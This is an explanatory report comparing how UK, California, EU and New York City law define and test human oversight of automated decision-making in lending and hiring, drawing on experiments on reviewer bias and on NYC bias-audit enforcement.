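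"Meaningful" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and most of its content will come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. On 31 March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that, under the draft, reviewers should have the training to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because designers work before there are any real cases. According to a lawyers' summary of the ICO's position, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

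The regulator has reason to be specific, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), also a draft, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to *AI and recruitment*, a guide by the law firm Edwin Coe, final guidance was expected later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. A government minister can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could turn the standard into a clear rule, or let a minister declare that a weak form of review is enough.

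The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never read the file.

### California's three-part test

California's rules apply to businesses that use *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT) for significant decisions. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of replies to public comments from the California Privacy Protection Agency, describes ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. The regulations spell out what it takes for a person to be involved. As the law firm Kegler Brown summarises them, the reviewer must:

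- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If any part is missing, the business has made the decision without human involvement.

This is easier to check than "meaningful", because an inspector can look for evidence of each part. Training records and a short test would show whether reviewers understand the score. The second part is still difficult to check, because analysis happens mostly in the reviewer's head. People may also dispute what other information is relevant, particularly if a business gives its reviewers a screen that shows only the score.

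California approved the regulations on 22 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CPPA. The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) says businesses must comply with the duties for significant decisions from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), systems already in use must meet the requirements by that date, and later systems must meet them before their first use. Significant decisions include providing or denying loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare.

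A business covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the technology on them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2025), the notice must explain how the system works and whether a person will review the output or can override it. People also get rights to access information and to opt out. Some of these rights have an exception for businesses that provide substantive human review. Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* describes a similar test for the person who hears an appeal.

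The law firm Littler tells employers that they can take a tool out of the rules entirely by making sure its users meet the three-part test, but adds that this may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. An employer can respond by hiring competent reviewers or by falsely claiming to have them. An employer that claims to meet the test doesn't have to send the notice, so applicants may never learn that there is a claim to challenge.

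The three laws differ in how much an organisation gains from a sham reviewer:

| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What human involvement takes a decision outside the rules? | Article 22 doesn't define it | "Meaningful" involvement | Review that meets all three parts of the test |
| What if the review isn't good enough? | The decision is prohibited unless an exception applies | The decision is usually allowed, with safeguards | The decision is allowed, with notice and rights to access and opt out |
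| Who can change the test? | EU lawmakers, with the Court interpreting the text | A minister, with Parliament's approval | The state privacy agency, by making new regulations |

Organizations have more to gain from a sham reviewer in the EU, where having one can make an otherwise prohibited decision lawful, than in Britain, where it mostly lets them avoid the safeguards. Britain's more permissive law may therefore lead to fewer sham reviewers, but it does so by allowing more decisions without any reviewer.

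### One loan officer under three laws

A loan officer might review 1,000 loan refusals made by her bank's software, confirming 980 of them in under a minute each and overturning the other 20.

In the EU, the answer may depend on where the score comes from. If the bank buys it from a credit agency, 98% looks a lot like "almost all cases", and the agency has probably made the decision before the officer opens the file. If the bank calculates the score itself, the SCHUFA judgment is less helpful, because the Court was concerned about a gap in protection between two companies, and here the bank has all the information. An inspector would have to ask whether the officer's approval means the decision is not solely automated, which the Court hasn't settled. If the decision is still solely automated, the bank needs an exception, most likely the one for contracts or the one for explicit consent.

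A British inspector would have to consider the profiling when assessing whether her involvement was meaningful. Based on the figures, the score appears to have produced nearly all the outcomes. If the inspector found no meaningful involvement, the bank could probably still refuse loans this way as long as it used no sensitive data and provided the safeguards.

Under California's test, the main question would be the second part, whether the officer analysed the applicant's other information. She seems to have the authority to change decisions, since she changed 20, and she may understand the score well, but she is much less likely to have analysed the other information in under a minute. If she didn't, the software is ADMT and the bank must give its applicants the notice and the other rights from January 2027. This assumes that the rules cover the bank's data. California's privacy law exempts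 personal information covered by the federal financial privacy act, which includes much of what banks hold on borrowers.

### What an inspector would need

The 98% doesn't prove carelessness, because the software may be good. The inspector needs to know how many of the refusals were wrong.

She could draw 200 of the 980 approved refusals at random, remove the score and the software's recommendation, and give the files to experienced officers who don't know the original outcome. If they would have granted 16 of the loans, or 8%, that suggests about 78 mistakes among the 980. Assuming the 20 refusals that the original officer overturned were also mistakes, that officer caught roughly one in five. If the fresh reviewers would have granted only one of the 200 loans, the estimate falls to about five missed mistakes, and the officer caught roughly four in five. Competent officers sometimes disagree,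 so two of them should assess each file to show how much disagreement is normal.

Even a good result wouldn't prove that the officer was involved, since someone who approves everything unread will usually be right if the software usually is. The inspector could add test files with planted errors, such as an income of €32,000 entered as €3,200, and see whether the officer notices. This resembles the test cases Citron wanted agencies to run, but it tests the reviewer as well as the software.

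The bank's logs should record when the officer opened each file, which documents she looked at, the software's output, and when and why she decided. If she opened the income documents in only 30 of the 980 cases, it would be hard to argue that she considered anything beyond the software's output in the other 950. Her workload also matters, since a target of 400 files in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each. The inspector should also check whether a manager reinstated any of the 20 decisions she overturned, because she may not have the authority to overrule the software in practice.

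A European data protection authority can collect this evidence even though a refused applicant can't, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they process data lawfully, so a bank that kept no record of its officer's work would struggle to show that she had done any.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

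On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the package described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposed Article 22 would list the cases in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. It would also let them use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. A loan applicant could then no longer argue, as they can now, that automation wasn't "necessary" because the bank could have asked a loan officer to decide.

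Industry supporters call this a clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states appear to have dropped the proposed change to Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the change was no longer in a draft of their first compromise text. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Two summaries of that position, law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, describe several amendments to the GDPR but mention none to Article 22.

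The European Parliament could still support the Commission's version. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that, as of October 2026, negotiations couldn't begin until the Parliament had agreed its own position. The original wording of Article 22 remains in force until the two sides adopt a new text.

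## Human oversight and logging in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers systems that only advise a human decision-maker as well as those that decide alone. A bank that has an employee review its software's decisions may therefore avoid Article 22 of the GDPR but not the Act, which relies on such reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. The Act places duties on the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The provider of a *high-risk* system must design it so that people can oversee it and it keeps logs. The deployer must appoint the overseers and store the logs. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, so no organisation has yet had to show that it complies.

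### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page in its online edition of the Act, gives two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI in products such as medical devices. The AI must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and EU product law must require a third-party assessment of that product.

The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Under essential services, for example, the list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness but excludes software that detects financial fraud.

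Under the Act, nobody has to calculate a score to classify a tool, unlike in Canadian departments. A tool that ranks job applicants is on the list whether it serves a bakery with 12 employees or a company with 100,000. The classification is therefore easy to check, but it also catches software that could hardly hurt anyone, so the Act has an exemption.

### The provider's exemption

An Annex III system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider can claim this if it intends the system for at least one of four kinds of work:

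- a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a table
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (for example, checking whether a teacher's marks have drifted)
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating applicants' documents

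A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it fits one of the four descriptions. Software that predicts how well each applicant would do the job therefore remains high-risk, however minor a role its vendor says it plays. An inspector can check whether a system profiles people without finding out how much weight recruiters give to its predictions. Whether a system is "materially influencing" a decision is harder to check, for the same reason that "draws strongly" was in the SCHUFA case.

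The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples. The Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May. As the law firm Freshfields reads them, a provider can't split a system into small parts and exempt each one. On that reading, a component can be exempt only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

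A provider can claim the exemption without approval. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified its system to get around the rules, it can fine the provider.

The original text (European Union, 2024) required the database entry to include the condition the provider relied on and a short summary of its reasons. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, removed the summary and the list of countries where the system is available. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) welcomes lawmakers' decision to keep this registration but objects that they weakened it.

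A reader of the database therefore learns that a vendor believes its tool performs only a narrow procedural task, but not why. This is still more than Canada requires departments to publish about systems they consider out of scope. Outsiders can count these claims and look for ones that don't fit the system's stated purpose, except for policing and migration systems, whose entries go into a section closed to the public.

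### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* begins with a general duty to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, tell deployers which ones to put in place, or both. The overseers must then be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
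- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

An inspector can test the last item by pressing the stop button. For a hiring tool, a safe state might mean that applications are left unranked and a recruiter has time to read them. If software controls water pressure, halting it the wrong way could cause the accident the button is meant to prevent.

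The other items are much harder to test. An employer could make its staff aware of automation bias with one slide in a training course, though they might soon forget it. Article 14 also doesn't require overseers to use their power to override. Unlike Canada's rule for its upper two levels, it doesn't require a person to decide any particular case. An overseer who watches 5,000 rankings a day and never changes one could comply, as long as she was able to change them.

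The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor. This is the closest the Act comes to an automatic halt for such a system, but it depends on the deployer judging that there is enough reason to act.

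Article 14 also contains one precise rule, for *remote biometric identification*, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. Both will accept only 4% if they work independently, but close to 20% if the second sees the first one's answer and usually agrees with it. An auditor would therefore need to know whether the second checker saw the first one's answer, as well as both names.

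The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A member state can therefore pass a law exempting its own police, although a false match probably does more damage in a police investigation than almost anywhere else.

### What the logs contain and who can get them

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The article leaves most other details open, but for remote biometric identification the logs must record at least four items: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor can use the last item to check compliance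 with the rule that two people verify a match.

For other systems, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of who reviewed an output or whether they changed it. A hiring tool could log every ranking it produced without recording the recruiter's part in the decision. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. It lists better evidence: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

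Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for longer if the system's purpose makes that appropriate, and other laws can set different periods. Disputes in which people might need the logs can last much longer than six months. The authority in Hesse took more than a year to reject OQ's complaint about SCHUFA. A company that treats six months as sufficient could lawfully delete its logs long before such a case reaches a judge.

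National authorities can demand logs from providers by making a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with the authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request information and documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If the regulator doesn't have what they need, it can ask the provider or deployer.

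The Act requires deployers to tell an applicant when they use a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about her. If the decision significantly affects her, she can usually ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She has no right under the Act to see the logs, so someone else has to check whether the explanation matches the records.

In most of these duties, a rule sits next to a standard in Kaplow's sense:

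| Duty | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Annex III systems that profile people are high-risk | Other systems may be exempt if they don't "materially" influence decisions |
| Biometric matches | Two people must confirm each match | Both need the "necessary" competence |
| Log storage | At least six months | Longer if the purpose makes it "appropriate" |
| Oversight | The deployer must assign overseers | People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" |
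| Suspension | The deployer must stop using the system | It must have "reason to consider" that there may be a risk |

An auditor working from the rules alone could confirm that a company had appointed an overseer, installed a stop button and kept six months of logs, but not whether the overseer would notice a bad recommendation.

### Technical standards and the delay

The EU expects technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. (These are documents written by standards bodies, not "standards" in Kaplow's sense.) The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, says they define how to meet the Act's requirements in practice. The Commission has asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the request covers logging and human oversight, among other areas. Some of the standards will carry a *presumption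 of conformity*, meaning authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the corresponding requirement of the Act. A standard could, for example, specify a test that overseers must pass before a system counts as effectively overseen.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the first standard to support the Act covers quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to organise its work. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. A standard of this kind can require a company to write procedures, but it is unlikely to specify how many errors an overseer must catch.

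The two standards that matter most here are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC sent its logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to its members for comment in May. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed both logging and human oversight as under development. An international logging standard had reached the final-draft stage by June but was not yet final, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

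To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that a standard that does well in the comment round can skip the formal vote. Comments on such a standard will have to wait for its next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a fundamental rights group spots a weak oversight test, the test might therefore be published unchanged.

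The reasons lawmakers gave for the postponement included late standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act. The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

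If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Selling one unit is enough to qualify, so a vendor that sells a hiring tool to a single employer in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to others for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Canada has a similar exemption for older systems, but Europe announced its cut-off well in advance, which gives vendors a reason to launch early.

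### Whether overseers catch errors

Article 14 rests on the assumption that a competent person who can override a system will do so when it is wrong. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, others stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be "meaningful". He concluded from the experimental evidence that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require.

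Green argues that oversight can therefore do harm. When critics point out that a controversial algorithm makes mistakes, an agency that wants to use it can promise that a person will review the results. The promise makes the algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, when it might otherwise have been rejected. If the reviewer then misses most of the mistakes, the algorithm is no better than before, but the agency and its vendor can blame the reviewer.

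This criticism applies only partly to the AI Act, which also has requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management. But under Article 14, oversight should deal in particular with risks that persist despite those measures. Overseers therefore have to find the errors that the engineers missed, which are probably the hardest to find.

The Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on this question, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back, as a stand-in for a loan. The researchers used the results to train "generic" models, which used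 gender and nationality to make their predictions, and "fair" models, which did not.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers assigned 460 to work without AI, 474 with a fair model and 477 with a generic one. Those with AI saw a grade for each applicant and the reasons for it. The researchers told them whether their model took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

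The warning made little difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. On their own, they had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model. When they used the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The fair model didn't reduce bias by nationality.

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a system's advice, and found no general automation bias, or tendency to defer to the system. The participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched those preferences.

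The tasks were artificial. Participants never met the applicants, and some questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. Real recruiters might do better if they had more information, or worse if they had less time. Still, the participants were experienced professionals who had money at stake and an explicit warning, which is more than many overseers will have. In its summary of the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

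A second experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), found much more deference. It had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations, in 1,526 scenarios. Participants chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favoured no racial group. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group up to 90% of the time.

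The two results are hard to reconcile as measurements of how much people trust AI, but in both experiments the system's bias affected the final choices. The evidence is also limited, as Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few hiring studies have compared the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by people using AI.

### Showing that oversight works

Human oversight sometimes succeeds. An article in The Parliament Magazine calling for mandatory oversight tests mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars in time and British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice. Overseers probably do best when they have information the system lacks or can see for themselves that it is wrong. A driver can see the lorry ahead, but a recruiter may never find out that a rejected applicant would have been excellent.

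Training, which the Act requires, is the most common reply to the critics, and it may help a little. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, people who took a test of their unconscious associations before screening CVs were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job. But the article in The Parliament Magazine also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Training about automation bias, the only bias Article 14 names, also doesn't address the tendency to override AI too often. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's study already did this, and a course warning them not to trust the AI might have made it worse.

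The professionals interviewed after that study asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Better training would hardly change that, so Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor outcomes for bias and review the overrides themselves.

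Override rates are easy to measure, but a high rate does not necessarily mean that oversight is reducing errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Its overseers correct 40 of the errors but also overturn 45 of the 900 correct recommendations. They have intervened in 8.5% of cases, and the number of errors has risen from 100 to 105.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that overseers correct and *w* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Oversight reduces the total number of errors only if:

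*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

In the example, overseers who correct 40% of the errors must overturn fewer than 4.5% of the correct recommendations to reduce the total number of errors. If the system's error rate falls to 1%, they must overturn fewer than about 0.4%. Useful oversight therefore becomes harder as the system becomes more accurate, although correcting a few grave errors could still justify getting a larger number of trivial decisions wrong.

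A provider or deployer could measure *c* and *w* before launch by giving overseers a realistic workload with planted errors. A rule might then require overseers to correct at least 60% of the errors and overturn no more than 2% of the correct outputs. With the original error rate, that would reduce the 100 errors to 58 or fewer. Green proposes something similar for government agencies, which would have to show evidence that their proposed oversight works and then give the public a chance to review the plan before adopting the algorithm.

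Tests of whether overseers catch AI errors can overstate how well they do in daily work, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested, and overseers who see a real error once a month may stop looking for one. Staff also change, so deployers would need to repeat the test after launch. These requirements would fit naturally in the unfinished European standard on human oversight. Because that standard has to cover hiring, lending and border control, it seems more likely to specify how companies should run a test than what result they need.

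## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023, while Europe's duties for high-risk hiring software won't apply until December 2027. Academics and state auditors have both checked the results of New York's law. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

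### What an employer has to do

The law applies to screening for jobs and promotions at offices in the city, and for remote jobs attached to those offices. It covers software used in the initial screening of applications or in the final choice, but not software that searches a résumé database or invites people to apply.

The published summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the figures for each group. The employer must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, which it can do by email, in the job advertisement or on its website. The notice must list the qualifications the tool assesses and explain how to request another selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", but the city's rules don't require employers to offer an alternative.

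A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones $500 to $1,500 each. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so an employer with many applicants might owe more.

### Which tools count

The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". A recruiter could reasonably say that almost any ranking tool substantially assists her. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adopted a much narrower definition in its final rule of April 2023. Under that rule, a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

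- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

According to an article in the National Law Review, the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the only factor in the decision or the most significant one.

If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview 60%, the tool isn't covered. If the employer splits the interview into two criteria, experience and communication, worth 30% each, the tool is covered because its score is now the heaviest criterion, although the score's share of the decision hasn't changed. If the score is one of three criteria with equal weight, the tool isn't covered.

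Most recruiters probably don't use percentages. They look at a ranking, read some CVs and decide whom to call. It is then hard to establish whether the ranking counted for more than the CVs, just as it is hard to establish whether a bank "draws strongly" on a credit score. The employer is the first to decide this, and the law doesn't require it to record its answer or report it to anyone. In the EU, a provider that claims an exemption for a hiring tool must at least register the claim.

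Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and have different duties, so an applicant may get a notice from one but not the other. They acknowledge that the narrow definition may encourage employers to rely less on software. It also spares employers the cost of auditing a tool that hardly affects their decisions. But an employer can get the same exemption just by claiming that its recruiters give more weight to something else.

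### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who move forward. The *impact ratio* compares this with the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 100 of 400 men, their selection rate is 25%. If it selects 45 of 300 women, their rate is 15%, and their impact ratio is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. To reach 0.80, the tool would need to select 60 women, 15 more.

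The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. Combinations can reveal differences that don't show up in the broader groups. In the city's worked example, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial or ethnic group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79.

That last figure comes from only 17 applicants, seven of whom the tool selected. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because small groups produce unstable results, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must still publish the group's selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

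Employers that use the same tool can also pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Suppose the employer that selected 25% of men and 15% of women joins nine others, which together assessed 4,500 men and 4,500 women and selected 30% of each. The pooled rates are 29.6% for men and 29.1% for women, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.98 instead of 0.60. Pooling makes the figures for small groups more reliable, but it can hide what happens at a particular company.

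### Tools that give scores

Some tools only score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above the median. The impact ratio compares scoring rates instead of selection rates. In the city's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

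The median may be far from the score an applicant needs to get an interview. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, it selects 18% of the men and 2% of the women. The ratio for interviews is 0.11, but the employer only has to publish the ratio based on the median.

### A number without a pass mark

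Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular action in response to an audit's results, according to the department's guidance. An employer can therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

People usually compare the ratio with 0.80, a figure from the federal government's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this *four-fifths guideline*, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. This is only a rule of thumb, and unlawful discrimination can be absent at a ratio of 0.75 or present at 0.85. The city uses the federal method of calculation but not the 80% threshold.

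Publishing a low ratio is still risky, because an applicant could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. The federal risk has probably fallen since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases a lower priority. But New York State expressly added disparate impact claims to its Human Rights Law in December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 may therefore decide that a city fine is a smaller risk than publishing the ratio.

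Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, even if it has to be arbitrary and blunt. An inspector could then tell from the published figures whether an employer had to act. A minimum would also give employers another reason to be selective about their data, and a single hiring decision could move a small group's ratio above or below it. A *safe harbour*, which shields employers from some legal liability if they publish their results, would reduce the incentive to hide them, but it would disadvantage the applicants the law is meant to help.

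Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Connecticut will require notices from October 2027, but not bias audits.

### Why silence doesn't prove a breach

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

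These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. It might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might be hiding an audit, or have posted one that the students missed. Some employers might also have sent notices by email, which the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't apply for any jobs.

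Wright and colleagues call this problem *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. Canada's missing impact assessments raise the same problem, since outsiders don't know how many systems needed one. When the researchers contacted employers with help from Consumer Reports, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York. The law had changed that company's behaviour, but its website would have looked the same if it had ignored the law.

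The 5% isn't an estimate for the whole city either, because the researchers sampled mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates and added employers already known to have published audits.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80. There is some evidence that employers publish selectively, although the tools may be that even-handed. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), auditors said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market fall below 0.80. Some had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with low ratios, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

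The published audits are of limited use to applicants. None of those in the study explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The audits also don't show how the employer's recruiters treat the same groups, so an applicant can't tell whether she would do better with a human recruiter.

More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and report great difficulty finding them and extracting the figures. The city has no central repository where employers must file their audits.

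### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective". The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

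Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that offers help with bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has proved these violations, and one company may account for several, so the figures don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

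Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the department took the 32 companies from those lists. Its review therefore couldn't detect employers that should have published an audit but hadn't.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it concerned. The department's records often omitted the subject of a complaint or its outcome. Even a perfect helpline might not have brought in many complaints, because applicants who receive no notice have little reason to suspect that software rejected them.

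The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since neither a missing audit nor an absence of complaints reveals much about compliance with this law.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to explain how to complain, track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and consult the city's technology office, whose help it had rarely used. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also didn't commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

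Wright and colleagues believed that the department could not investigate without a complaint, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows it to.

### What the city has changed since

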